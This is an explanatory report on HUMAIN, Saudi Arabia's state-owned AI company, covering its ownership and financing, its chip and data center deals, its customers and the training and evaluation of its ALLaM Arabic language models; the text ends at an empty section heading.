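# HUMAIN: Saudi Arabia's state AI company and its chip deals

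## What HUMAIN is, who owns it and where its money comes from

HUMAIN is a Saudi Arabian artificial intelligence company based in Riyadh. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched it in May 2025 and owns 51% of it. The oil company Saudi Aramco owns the other 49%. HUMAIN buys American AI chips, installs them in data centers in Saudi Arabia and rents out the computing power. It also develops ALLaM, a family of Arabic and English language models. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company and Tareq Amin is its chief executive.

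People who study AI governance follow HUMAIN mainly because of the chips. An AI chip (also called an accelerator or GPU) is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Training makes a model from data, and inference runs the finished model for users. Both need many chips, so whoever holds a lot of computing capacity has a say in who can train and run advanced models, and on what terms. That capacity is usually measured by the electrical power a data center can supply to its computers, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). American companies design the leading chips, and a seller needs an export license to ship them to Saudi Arabia. The license is permission from the US Commerce Department to send controlled goods to a given buyer.

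HUMAIN is an unusual customer because a head of government chairs it, state institutions supply most of its money, and another government decides whether its chip orders can be shipped. As a state buyer, it can order chips well before any commercial tenant has asked for them, but it still needs the money to pay for them, and its plans are large even for a fund worth about $900 billion.

### How PIF put the company together

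PIF announced HUMAIN on 12 May 2025, in the week of President Trump's visit to Saudi Arabia. PIF, in *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), described a single operating company that would invest across the whole AI business, buy hardware and "streamline various data center initiatives". Saudi Arabia already had several state AI efforts, and HUMAIN was a way to put them under one management. By late October 2025 PIF had moved the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, which it wholly owned, into HUMAIN. HUMAIN also took over the work on ALLaM, which a government agency, the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), had begun. The company's speed in its first months was partly due to what it inherited.

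Mohammed bin Salman, the crown prince and prime minister, chairs both HUMAIN and the board of PIF, its majority shareholder. Amin manages the business and speaks for it in public.

PIF divides HUMAIN's work into four lines: data centers; the computing infrastructure and cloud platforms through which customers rent time on the chips; AI models, chiefly ALLaM; and what PIF calls "solutions", meaning applications for companies and public bodies. Nearly all the financing HUMAIN has arranged or sought is for the first two, because buildings, power lines and chips cost far more than software.

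### Aramco's 49%

PIF was HUMAIN's only shareholder for its first year and a half. That began to change on 28 October 2025, when PIF and Aramco signed a non-binding term sheet, a document that sets out the main points of a deal before the contracts are written. The deal still needed definitive agreements and regulatory approvals (PIF, 2025). Aramco was to acquire a "significant minority stake" and PIF was to keep the majority, with both contributing AI assets and staff. The announcement did not give a price or a percentage.

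Aramco completed its acquisition of a 49% stake in HUMAIN on 1 November 2026 (Arab News, *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*, 2026). Under the terms in the joint statement, reproduced in Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026), Aramco takes the stake through a wholly owned subsidiary and contributes about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026. It also contributes "AI, compute, and digital assets", which the statement does not itemise or value.

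Aramco's $2.6 billion goes into HUMAIN, not to PIF, and can pay for chips and construction. Dividing that sum by 49% gives about $5.3 billion, but HUMAIN would be worth that only if the assets Aramco is handing over were worth nothing. The statement covers cash for 2026 only and doesn't commit Aramco to a particular sum for later years.

Aramco becomes a customer as well as an owner. Under the joint statement, it would use HUMAIN's infrastructure to build industrial applications, and would earn money from AI and digital assets it already holds.

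PIF holds 51% of HUMAIN's shares, an ordinary majority, which in most companies is enough to choose the board and, through it, the management. The Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah, in *Aramco Completes Acquisition of 49% of Humain* (2026, in Arabic), reported from PIF and Aramco's joint statement that both shareholders will oversee HUMAIN's growth plans. They did not set out in that statement how they divide board seats or which decisions need Aramco's consent. A shareholder with 49% can usually block the largest decisions, such as changes to a company's statutes, so PIF probably controls daily business but shares control over the largest decisions with Aramco. This division matters less to outsiders than it might elsewhere, because the Saudi state controls both PIF and Aramco.

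PIF's 51% stake also leaves little room for dilution. If HUMAIN sold new shares amounting to 2% of the enlarged company and PIF bought none of them, PIF would fall slightly below half. A stock market listing of any normal size would be several times larger than that, so it would also end PIF's majority unless Aramco sold some of its own shares instead. The state could still keep a majority by counting PIF's and Aramco's holdings together.

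### HUMAIN as an investor

HUMAIN's spending is comparable in scale to the money it has raised. In February 2026 it announced that it had invested $3 billion in the Series E funding round of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. That is more than all the cash Aramco is putting into HUMAIN for 2026. The $3 billion presumably came from PIF, since Aramco was still nine months from closing its own deal.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, soon acquired xAI, and HUMAIN received SpaceX shares in exchange for its xAI stake, as Bowden (2026) also reported in *xAI Receives $3B Investment From Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN*. SpaceX then went public in June 2026. It sold its shares at $135 each, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Elon Musk's SpaceX raises record-breaking $75B after pricing IPO at $135*. Because SpaceX is now listed, HUMAIN could raise cash by selling its shares or borrowing against them once any restrictions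 on early investors have lapsed.

The stake gives HUMAIN little influence, although the company described itself as a "significant minority shareholder" as a result of the investment. *Elon Musk's SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO* (Chowdhury, 2026) put Musk's share of SpaceX at 48.4%, which implies that the whole company is worth about $1.9 trillion. A $3 billion holding would be less than 0.2% of that. HUMAIN's holding may be worth more or less than the company paid, depending on the terms of the exchange.

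Besides shares, HUMAIN gained a link to a prospective user of its data centers, because xAI had already agreed to develop 500 MW of capacity with it in Saudi Arabia. HUMAIN now wants to make such ties a condition of investment. Amin has outlined a venture capital fund of $10 billion or more that could start by the end of 2026. Hancock (2026) reported in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* that the fund will back only companies that commit to using Saudi data centers for part of their computing or to establishing a workforce in the kingdom. "We don't do passive investments," Amin said. A separate vehicle, Humain Limitless, is meant to support AI companies inside Saudi Arabia.

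Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates called the fund "industrial policy in a venture wrapper" in an interview with Hancock, and the description seems fair. The fund also makes demand harder to judge. If HUMAIN gives a start-up money and the start-up spends some of it on HUMAIN's computers, the revenue is real in the accounts but is weak evidence that other customers would buy without HUMAIN's funding.

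### The turn to outside money

State capital has paid for most of HUMAIN's growth so far. PIF did not disclose how much of its own money it has put in, either in its launch announcement or in its two announcements with Aramco. State money is becoming harder to get. PIF (2026) described its 2026–2030 strategy as one of "maximizing long-term returns" and included AI among the themes it will keep investing in. Kurt Davis Jr, who heads debt and capital advisory for the Middle East and Africa at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that PIF has been explicit that the companies it owns must take less money from the state.

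HUMAIN aims to list its shares in both Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. "In three to four years, this company needs to be listed," Amin said in October 2025, according to Semafor's *Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN sharpens AI playbook* (2025). By September 2026 he was assembling a team to prepare for the listing, but HUMAIN had not announced a definite timetable or the size of the offering, according to Arab News in *From launch to IPO* (2026).

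Davis thought a listing would give HUMAIN capital that investors cannot call back, as well as audited accounts that would make its debt cheaper. But Davis was concerned that a 2029 listing would come in the middle of construction, with most of the spending still ahead. Audited accounts would also help outsiders, since almost everything now known about HUMAIN's finances comes from press releases and unnamed sources.

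HUMAIN has pursued three other ways to raise money before 2029, some much firmer than others.

- In October 2025 HUMAIN agreed to build data centers with AirTrunk, an operator that the private equity firm Blackstone and Canada's public pension investor own. Bloomberg, in *Blackstone, Riyadh's Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025), put the initial investment at about $3 billion.
- In May 2026 Maccioni reported for Reuters, from two people with knowledge of the matter, that HUMAIN had hired Goldman Sachs to advise on a financing package of at least 20 billion riyals ($5.3 billion) for data centers and GPUs.
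- In September 2026 Al-Eqtisadiah, in *Saudi Arabia's Humain Targets a $2.5 Billion Fund to Build Data Centers* (2026, in Arabic), reported a plan to raise that sum from Saudi and foreign investors. It too relied on unnamed people. The fund would help pay for 250 MW that HUMAIN is building with the Saudi contractor Al Moammar Information Systems, and the project could eventually grow to 1 GW.

Money is not the only attraction of outside investors, who may also make it easier for HUMAIN to obtain American chips.

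### Two loans, and what they imply about cost

HUMAIN's firmest borrowing arrangement to date is also with the state. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, HUMAIN and the National Infrastructure Fund, a Saudi government lender known as Infra, announced a non-binding framework of up to $1.2 billion for as much as 250 MW of data centers. HUMAIN had not yet secured any of the money, although the Arab News headline was *PIF-backed Humain secures up to $1.2bn to expand AI infrastructure* (2026).

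Ten months later, on 8 November 2026, the two sides turned part of it into a contract by signing two loans worth up to $667 million in total, a little over half of the January figure. According to *Saudi Arabia's Infra & HUMAIN Sign $667 Million AI Financing Deals* (CairoScene, 2026), the first loan, of up to $293.3 million, is for buying and deploying about 25 MW of GPUs. The second, of up to $373.3 million, is for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could serve up to 1 GW of future data centers, forty times the capacity of the GPUs. Building this power infrastructure early makes sense if it takes longer to get than chips, but it will be costly if the tenants never come.

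The chip loan also permits a rough estimate of what HUMAIN's ambitions would cost. Dividing $293.3 million by 25 MW gives about $11.7 million per megawatt. HUMAIN's target is 3 GW by 2030, or 3,000 MW, and chips for all of it at that rate would cost about $35 billion. (In September the company was still speaking of 1.9 GW by 2030, which would bring the figure down to some $22 billion.)

This estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. Lenders seldom finance an entire purchase, and neither side has said that this loan covers the full price of the chips. Alvarez & Marsal expects debt to supply about three-quarters of the capital for Saudi Arabia's AI and cloud expansion, $32 billion out of $42 billion. If Infra's loan covers the same share of the chips it pays for, the chips cost about $15.4 million per megawatt, and 3 GW would need $46 billion. Neither figure includes the buildings.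 However, the 25 MW figure is approximate, the loan amount is a maximum, and chip prices in 2029 may be very different from those in 2026.

Against $35 billion, the money that HUMAIN has lined up looks like this:

| Source of money | Amount | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aramco's cash | about $2.6 billion | Transaction closed; payable during 2026 |
| Infra loan for chips | up to $293 million | Signed |
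| Infra loan for grid connections | up to $373 million | Signed |
| AirTrunk partnership | about $3 billion at first | Agreed with the partner in October 2025 |
| Data center fund | $2.5 billion | Reported plan |
| Package with Goldman Sachs advising | at least $5.3 billion | Reported plan |

The first three rows total about $3.3 billion, or 9% of the estimate, all of it backed by Saudi state bodies or state-controlled companies. All six rows total $14 billion, or 40%, but that overstates the money available for chips because the reported plans may overlap and some of the money would go into buildings. The table excludes PIF's own contributions and the SpaceX shares. PIF could close much of the gap by itself, but its new strategy makes that less likely than it was in 2025.

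The Goldman Sachs package shows how far HUMAIN's financing falls short of its plans. Ismail (2026), in *Goldman Sachs to arrange $5.3bn financing for Humain's data centers*, reported that it would help fund 2 GW of data centers and GPUs. That is under $2.7 million per megawatt, less than a quarter of the cost of chips alone implied by the Infra loan, so the package can only be a first installment.

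Most of the rest would have to be debt, and data center lenders want projects to have tenants. *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) summarizes Infra's published criteria, which require that customers have contracted for at least half of a project's capacity, or be in advanced negotiations over it, when the financing closes. How much HUMAIN can borrow therefore depends on how much of its capacity it can fill.

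## The chips and data centers: what was announced and what has been built

HUMAIN has announced chip deals that would fill more than 2 GW of data centers, but the chips it had running by late 2026 probably use less than 100 MW. Some gap is normal for a nineteen-month-old company, because large data centers take years to build. But most of the announced capacity is still only planned, and some of the deals may cover the same chips.

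### The supply deals

| Supplier and date | Product and quantity | Kind of commitment | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, May 2025 | Up to 500 MW over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s | Announced partnership | First Nvidia chips arrived in December 2025 |
| Nvidia, November 2025 | Up to 600,000 GPUs over three years, in Saudi Arabia and the US | Plan | A B300 cloud of undisclosed size is running |
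| Nvidia, October 2026 | About 6,000 B300s (14 MW) and 21,000 Vera Rubins (70 MW) | Plan; the Vera Rubin part awaits final agreements | B300s due from late 2026, Vera Rubins from mid-2027 |
| AMD, May 2025 | 500 MW over five years, $10 billion | Announced deal | Now part of the joint venture below |
| AMD and Cisco, November 2025 | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | Joint venture | First systems running; up to 250 MW more from 2027 |
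| Qualcomm, May 2025 | Inference data centers, no quantity | Initial agreement | Led to the October deal |
| Qualcomm, October 2025 | 200 MW of AI200 and AI250 racks from 2026 | Target | HUMAIN has received 1,024 accelerators of an older type |
| Groq | Inference site that came from Aramco | Inherited partnership | No confirmed size |

Nvidia is the largest prospective supplier. The day after HUMAIN's launch, NVIDIA (2025) announced that HUMAIN would build up to 500 MW of data centers over five years, beginning with a supercomputer of 18,000 GB300 chips. Six months later, HUMAIN (2025) spoke of up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs within three years. That total includes chips for data centers in the United States, which HUMAIN wants to develop with the American company Global AI. HUMAIN did not say how many chips would go to each country. The US export license issued that month covered up to 35,000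 chips, about 6% of the total.

The first Nvidia shipment reached HUMAIN at the end of December 2025. Amin announced it on LinkedIn, but the lines quoted in Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025) don't include the number of chips or the model. HUMAIN was renting out a cloud of B300 systems by the time of the Leap technology conference, which opened in Riyadh on 31 August 2026. It planned to expand that cloud to about 35 MW by mid-2027, according to the trade newsletter Middle East AI News.

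HUMAIN announced 84 MW of Nvidia chips in October 2026. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) relayed the breakdown from the Emirati newspaper The National: 14 MW of B300s, 50 MW of Vera Rubins for an unnamed US customer and 20 MW of Vera Rubins for HUMAIN's own cloud. If the B300s are also for HUMAIN's cloud, its share is 34 MW by August 2027, almost exactly what it had already announced at Leap. In that case, only the US customer's 50 MW was new. HUMAIN did not say in its announcement whether the 84 MW counts toward its earlier targets.

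AMD, Nvidia's main rival, has the most ambitious plan after Nvidia's, and it has changed more. It began as a $10 billion deal for 500 MW over five years, as Fortune (2025) reported. In November 2025, AMD, HUMAIN and the network equipment maker Cisco announced a joint venture to deploy up to 1 GW by 2030. Their statement, carried by Mid-East.Info as *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN to Form Joint Venture* (2025), set out a first phase of 100 MW using MI450 GPUs, to begin operating in 2026.

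HUMAIN got AMD systems running in 2026, but with an earlier generation of GPUs. AMD (2026) announced on 31 August that its MI355X GPUs were serving customers in Saudi Arabia, without giving the size of the installation. The newer MI400 series would follow in a phase of up to 250 MW, with the first capacity coming online in the second half of 2027. AMD described the goal of 1 GW by 2030 as "on track", but the first large phase seems to have slipped by about a year.

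Qualcomm is furthest behind its announced target. Covington (2025), the law firm that advised Qualcomm on the deal, wrote that HUMAIN was "targeting" 200 MW of AI200 and AI250 racks starting in 2026. HUMAIN has received 1,024 Cloud AI 100 accelerators, an older product, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN deploys 1,024 Qualcomm AI 100 accelerators*. Qualcomm expected the AI200 to be available by the end of 2026 and the AI250 from 2027. Even if each delivered accelerator drew 1.4 kW, as much as a top AMD GPU, together they would use under 1.5 MW, less than 1% of the target.

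Groq, an American start-up, makes chips for inference only. Aramco began working with it before HUMAIN existed, so HUMAIN inherited the Groq site, as it did ALLaM, rather than building it itself.

### Why buy from so many suppliers

Training and inference place different demands on hardware. To train a large model, thousands of chips work on one problem and constantly exchange results, so one slow connection or mismatched component delays all the others. This favors large blocks of identical chips with very fast networking, which Nvidia sells as a package with software that most AI engineers already know. For inference, one chip or a small group can answer a user's request without waiting for the others, and the buyer cares mostly about the cost of each answer.

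Memory matters a great deal for inference because the chips must read the model's parameters repeatedly as they produce text. AMD competes on memory, and a server with eight of its MI355X GPUs holds 2.3 terabytes of fast memory, enough for very large models. AMD's GPUs can also train models, while HUMAIN is buying Qualcomm's racks only for inference.

A buyer with several suppliers can bargain over price, and can still get chips when one supplier has sold out. AMD and Cisco are also founding investors in the joint venture, so they share some of the risk. But engineers must adapt software to each type of chip, and a customer who wants to train on Nvidia hardware can't simply move to idle Qualcomm racks. Having several suppliers also doesn't protect HUMAIN from a change in US policy, since all of them are American.

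### How much power the chips would need

The October 2026 deal implies about 2.3 kW of power for each B300 GPU (14 MW for 6,000) and 3.3 kW for each Vera Rubin (70 MW for 21,000). Both figures are higher than the power the chip alone uses, presumably because they include the rest of the server, the network and perhaps the cooling.

At those rates, 600,000 GPUs would need between 1.4 and 2 GW. In May 2025 Nvidia expected 500 MW to power "several hundred thousand" GPUs, but it would now power only about 150,000 Vera Rubins or 215,000 B300s.

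HUMAIN also raised its 2030 capacity target from 1.9 GW to 3 GW between September and November 2026, and Hancock reported that it wants more than 6 GW by 2034. The higher 2030 target fits the supply deals better. The 600,000 Nvidia GPUs, 1 GW from AMD and 200 MW from Qualcomm total 2.6 to 3.2 GW. However, some of the Nvidia chips would go to the United States, and HUMAIN wants all 600,000 by late 2028, two years before the capacity deadline.

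Data centers in Saudi Arabia had a total of 467 MW of capacity in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021. HUMAIN would have to add about 467 MW a year for four years to reach 1.9 GW by the end of 2030, and more than 700 MW a year to reach 3 GW. The national target for 2030, which covers every operator, is only 1.5 GW.

Saudi Arabia probably has enough electricity overall. IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026), a paid newswire article, estimates that 6.6 GW of data centers would use about 16% of what the grid now delivers, a large share for one industry. The more immediate problem is getting power to particular sites. Each needs substations and transformers, and transformers take two to four years to arrive. In the first half of 2026, contractors were still bidding for a large supply point and two substations that HUMAIN's sites would depend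 on. Capacity that lacks a grid connection today will be hard to open before 2028, regardless of chip supply.

### Building the data centers

HUMAIN planned its first two sites in Riyadh and in Dammam, on the Gulf coast. Amin said in August 2025 that work had begun on both and that they would open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). HUMAIN has data center space in use, since customers are running workloads on its chips, but there is no public confirmation that either site reached 100 MW.

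*Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026), in the Middle Eastern construction trade publication MEED, reports that in October 2026 HUMAIN was seeking a contractor to design and build a data center in Riyadh called Al-Saad. The tender was for 100 MW, with an option to double it. MEED estimated the contract at $1 billion, or $10 million per megawatt, excluding chips. Al-Saad may be an additional site. If it is instead the one Amin promised for early 2026, its main construction contract was still open months after the promised opening date.

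The clearest case of construction under way is at Oxagon, Neom's industrial city on the Red Sea. HUMAIN and the Saudi developer DataVolt have started work on 100 MW of capacity there, which they expect to be available in 2028 (MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026)). It is part of a 360 MW first phase of a campus that could reach 1.5 GW. The original agreement, which DataVolt and Neom signed in February 2025, planned 1.5 GW for the first phase alone, all of it working by 2028. That is 15 times the capacity now expected that year.

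Other projects are at an earlier stage. The initial $3 billion of the AirTrunk partnership would pay for the buildings of roughly 300 MW at Al-Saad's price, but it has not yet added any running capacity. In December 2025 HUMAIN formed a joint venture for up to 1 GW with center3, the data center arm of the Saudi telecoms group stc. In September 2026 it chose a contractor for the infrastructure of a 6 GW campus, on terms that involve the contractor early, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). A contractor hired this way usually helps with the design before the parties agree on the full price, so the award is still far from 6 GW of construction.

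### What is running now

HUMAIN does not publish how many megawatts it has in operation, but its chips allow a rough estimate. Middle East AI News reported from Leap that Amin said HUMAIN would deploy 13,000 AMD GPUs during 2026. Each can draw up to 1.4 kW, so the chips alone would need up to 18 MW. At the B300 rate of 2.3 kW per GPU, the figure is about 30 MW. Adding 14 MW for the B300s due from the fourth quarter and about 1 MW for Qualcomm's accelerators brings the estimate to 45 MW.

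That would be about a tenth of the capacity of all Saudi data centers in early 2026, assuming everything due in 2026 arrives on time. The figure excludes the Groq site, any B300s that HUMAIN installed before the October deal, and the cluster of 18,000 GB300s that HUMAIN planned to launch with xAI. That cluster would add about 42 MW if it were running, but the total would still be below 100 MW, less than half of what Amin had forecast for Riyadh and Dammam by the middle of 2026.

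The computing capacity HUMAIN has installed seems to be busy. The company says over 90% of its B300 cloud is in use. Middle East AI News took this as confirmation that demand exceeds supply, but it is weaker evidence than that, because a cluster of a few megawatts is easy to fill. One of the first customers is also a government body, the Saudi Ministry of Commerce, which uses the cloud for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. A lender can therefore learn little from the figure about whether private companies would rent a gigawatt.

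### Who has agreed to use the capacity

HUMAIN's plans therefore depend more on large customers than on current use. The company has announced six such customers or partners, but has not published a binding contract in which any of them agrees to use and pay for capacity (an offtake contract).

| Customer or partner | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 500 MW or more | Framework agreement, November 2025 |
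| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Up to 150,000 accelerators | Joint plan, November 2025 |
| Together AI | 250 MW | Announced agreement, August 2026 |
| Cohere | At least 50 MW from late 2027 | Announced agreement, July 2026 |
| Nebius | Up to 50 MW at Oxagon | Preliminary framework, October 2026 |
| Unnamed US customer | 50 MW from June 2027 | Awaiting final agreements |

Without AWS, these come to about 900 MW. AWS's accelerators would need another 350 to 500 MW at the rates above, but this is only a rough guide because not all of them are Nvidia chips. HUMAIN described them in November 2025 as Nvidia GPUs, whereas Amazon included its own Trainium chips in the 150,000. AWS is also more a partner than a tenant, because it would deploy and manage the chips in Riyadh and sell services that run on them. The final demand would therefore have to come from AWS's customers.

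The xAI project is the largest and one of the least certain. *HUMAIN & xAI Partner to Develop Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (Parvathy S) describes it as a framework agreement, which normally sets out what two companies intend to do and leaves quantities and prices for later contracts. HUMAIN's $3 billion investment in xAI gives both sides a reason to continue but does not oblige xAI to rent anything.

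Together AI, a San Francisco company that rents out computing for open AI models, is closer to an ordinary commercial tenant. It would use HUMAIN's chips in a new 250 MW data center, which Techstrong IT reported would roughly triple its capacity. The company expects the partnership to bring in $5 billion a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *American AI startup to set up camp in Saudi Arabia* (2026). That is optimistic, because it works out at $20 million per megawatt, or about $5 to $8 per GPU per hour with every GPU rented all year. Investors valued Together AI at $8.3 billion in July 2026, so HUMAIN would be relying on a fairly small company to pay very large bills.

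Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, has perhaps the firmest of the smaller deals. *Cohere lands compute and development deal with Saudi Arabia’s AI firm Humain* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that HUMAIN "is committing" at least 50 MW and that the companies did not disclose the financial terms. The supply would start in late 2027, according to Semafor's *Saudi AI champion HUMAIN to supply compute to Canada startup Cohere* (2026). HUMAIN's commitment to supply computing power does not mean that Cohere has committed to pay for it, and only a commitment from Cohere to pay would help HUMAIN borrow.

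Nebius, which rents out AI computing from data centers in several countries, would take up to half of the first 100 MW at Oxagon under a preliminary framework (Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*). That share could be enough to meet Infra's lending criteria, so even a preliminary deal may help HUMAIN and DataVolt if they seek a loan from Infra.

### The risk of attack

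In March 2026, during the war the United States and Israel had begun against Iran, drones struck AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. Data centers are hard to protect from drones because they are large and fixed, and their equipment takes a long time to replace. The danger differs between HUMAIN's sites. Dammam is less than 100 km from Bahrain, Riyadh is several hundred kilometers inland, and Oxagon is on the opposite coast.

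HUMAIN told Bloomberg in September 2026 that its timetable remained on track despite the war, Hancock reported. The company had reason to say so, and the statement is hard to check without confirmation for Riyadh and Dammam. Its customers' behavior is better evidence. Cohere, Together AI and Nebius all announced their deals after the strikes, so the attacks did not stop them from negotiating. Whether they will accept the risk in a binding contract may depend on what they want to run. A company training a model can save its progress and resume elsewhere after an attack, with some delay, but one that serves users around the clock needs spare capacity ready elsewhere.

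## ALLaM and HUMAIN's other language products

HUMAIN also uses its computers to offer its own language models. It inherited the best known, ALLaM, which SDAIA had started because models trained mostly on English handled Arabic badly and at high cost. But by late 2026, the largest Arabic model HUMAIN offered was one it had commissioned from a Chinese company. General-purpose models now handle Arabic so well that the argument for a national model depends more on control than on language.

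### Why Arabic is hard for models trained on English

The main shortage is Arabic text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024), SDAIA's paper on its models, reports 4 trillion tokens of usable English but only 270 billion of original Arabic, about a fifteenth as much. Most of that is Modern Standard Arabic, the language of news, law and schoolbooks. People speak and text in dialects that differ widely from Morocco to the Gulf, have no fixed spelling and leave far less written material.

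The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, adds to the problem. The Arabic word *wasayaktubunaha*, "and they will write it", has ten letters in Arabic script. A tokenizer whose only Arabic tokens are single letters cuts it into ten tokens. One without even those letters uses the bytes in which computers store them, two per letter, and needs twenty. The English phrase takes about five. Bari and colleagues found that Llama 2, the Meta model they started from, often split Arabic words into letters or bytes. Text split this way costs more to train on and takes longer to generate, and less of it fits into the fixed number of tokens a model can process at once.

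### The 2024 recipe

SDAIA's team adapted Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and trained another 7-billion-parameter model from scratch.

To adapt Llama 2, the team first trained a tokenizer on Arabic text and added the new tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary. A model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, and Llama 2 had none for the new tokens. The team therefore split each new token with Llama 2's original tokenizer and used the average of the pieces' embeddings as its starting embedding. The model learned much faster with these starting embeddings than with random ones.

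The next step was continued pretraining. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and continued pretraining resumes that process from a finished model. The two smaller models trained on 1.2 trillion tokens and the largest on 600 billion, about 45% Arabic and 55% English. Half of the Arabic was machine-translated from English. The English was included to prevent "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old skills while learning new ones, and the translated text also helped with this. Even so, the smaller models scored somewhat lower than before on an English test of everyday understanding, while the largest improved in both languages. The model trained from scratch started with 4 trillion tokens of English, followed by the same mixture.

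A pretrained model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer them, using examples of prompts with good answers. The team collected 12 million examples, then halved the set with stricter quality checks and got equally good results.

The last step was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. The team started with 25,854 such pairs, on subjects that included religion, human rights and illegal activities. People checked the preferred answers, so their judgment determined much of what the model was trained to favor on sensitive subjects.

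All this took about 5 million GPU-hours, or about 200 days on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips. The table gives the finished chat models' scores in percent. Arabic MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and general knowledge. The ETEC questions come from Saudi state exams, and the training team had no access to them.

| Model | Arabic MMLU | ETEC | English MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.3 | 26.7 | 46.4 |
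| ALLaM 7B, adapted | 66.9 | 63.0 | 58.3 |
| ALLaM 7B, from scratch | 69.2 | 67.3 | 62.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 40.8 | 30.6 | 61.2 |
| ALLaM 70B, adapted | 75.9 | 78.4 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2 72B | 71.5 | 75.2 | 82.3 |

Adapting Llama 2 doubled its score on Arabic MMLU. Training from scratch added only another 2.3 points, although SDAIA used more than four times as many training tokens. For a government that wants a model with good Arabic soon, adapting someone else's looks like the better choice, but training from scratch gives it control over all the training data.

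The adapted 7B model scored 41.5% on Arabic MMLU before fine-tuning, and about three-quarters of its gain on the test appeared only after that step. Fine-tuning may have taught it how to answer exam questions as well as what the answers were, but the team probably hadn't simply trained on the test, because the model improved by a similar amount on ETEC questions it hadn't seen.

The comparison with Qwen2, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was an early sign that such foreign models could outperform a national one in Arabic. Qwen2 did better than ALLaM 70B on five of the paper's eight Arabic tests, one of them by a very small margin, though ALLaM 70B did better on both exams written in Arabic.

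### ALLaM 34B and HUMAIN Chat

In August 2025 HUMAIN launched ALLaM 34B, a model with 34 billion parameters, in a free chatbot called HUMAIN Chat. It was the first ALLaM model that HUMAIN rather than SDAIA had built, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*. The app could search the web and take spoken questions in several dialects, and at first only people in Saudi Arabia could use it.

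Arab News' *Tech company Humain to launch Allam, first Saudi-developed Arabic AI model* (2025) described ALLaM 34B as developed from scratch in the kingdom. HUMAIN wrote in its launch statement that the model "builds on" SDAIA's earlier models, and that more than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators had helped refine it. These accounts may be compatible, but there seems to be no public technical paper showing how much of the 34B model was new.

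HUMAIN also said that Cohere had verified ALLaM 34B, on the MMLU test, as the most advanced Arabic model "built in the Arab world", which excludes all American and Chinese competitors. Cohere is now a less independent judge because it agreed in July 2026 to a deal with HUMAIN that covers development as well as computing power.

The most detailed outside test dates from the month of the launch. Nacar (2025), in *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, typed 23 prompts into HUMAIN Chat five times each, for a total of 115 answers. Three AI models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) graded each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, fluency, following instructions, safety and, where relevant, use of the right dialect.

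| Category | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing Arabic with English or Latin letters | 4.92 | 4.85 to 5.00 |
| Writing letters and essays | 4.92 | 4.88 to 4.97 |
| Factual knowledge | 4.77 | 4.65 to 4.89 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 4.74 | 4.66 to 4.81 |
| Reasoning about numbers and time | 4.64 | 4.49 to 4.79 |
| Safety overall | 4.54 | 4.43 to 4.65 |
| Dialects | 4.21 | 4.09 to 4.34 |
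| Prompt injection, jailbreaks and data extraction (each) | 4.20 | 4.20 to 4.20 |

The last row covers attempts to override the model's instructions, get around its safety rules or make it reveal hidden information. Its interval has zero width only because the judges gave the same marks each time. Five answers to one prompt are weak evidence of how the model would handle a different attack. The other intervals are probably too narrow for the same reason.

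Dialects were the weakest ordinary category, and the scores for individual dialects were lower than the reported average of 4.21. Levantine Arabic scored 2.73 and Moroccan 3.3, while Egyptian Arabic and the Saudi dialects Najdi and Hijazi each scored about 3.8. These scores average about 3.5, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The model usually understood a dialect but replied in formal Arabic. When Nacar asked in Najdi about the weather, it often answered in English, yet the AI judges gave Najdi a perfect mark for dialect. That is a good reason to doubt AI judges on dialect, which should distinguish a national model from others.

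Nacar also had people review some answers and reported high agreement between them and the AI judges, but gave no figure. Nacar tested no rival chatbot on the same prompts, so the study can't show whether HUMAIN Chat was better than ChatGPT in Arabic. Because Nacar could reach the model only through the app, the test couldn't separate ALLaM's own abilities from the effects of the app's search tools and filters.

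### ALLaM beside the models of 2026

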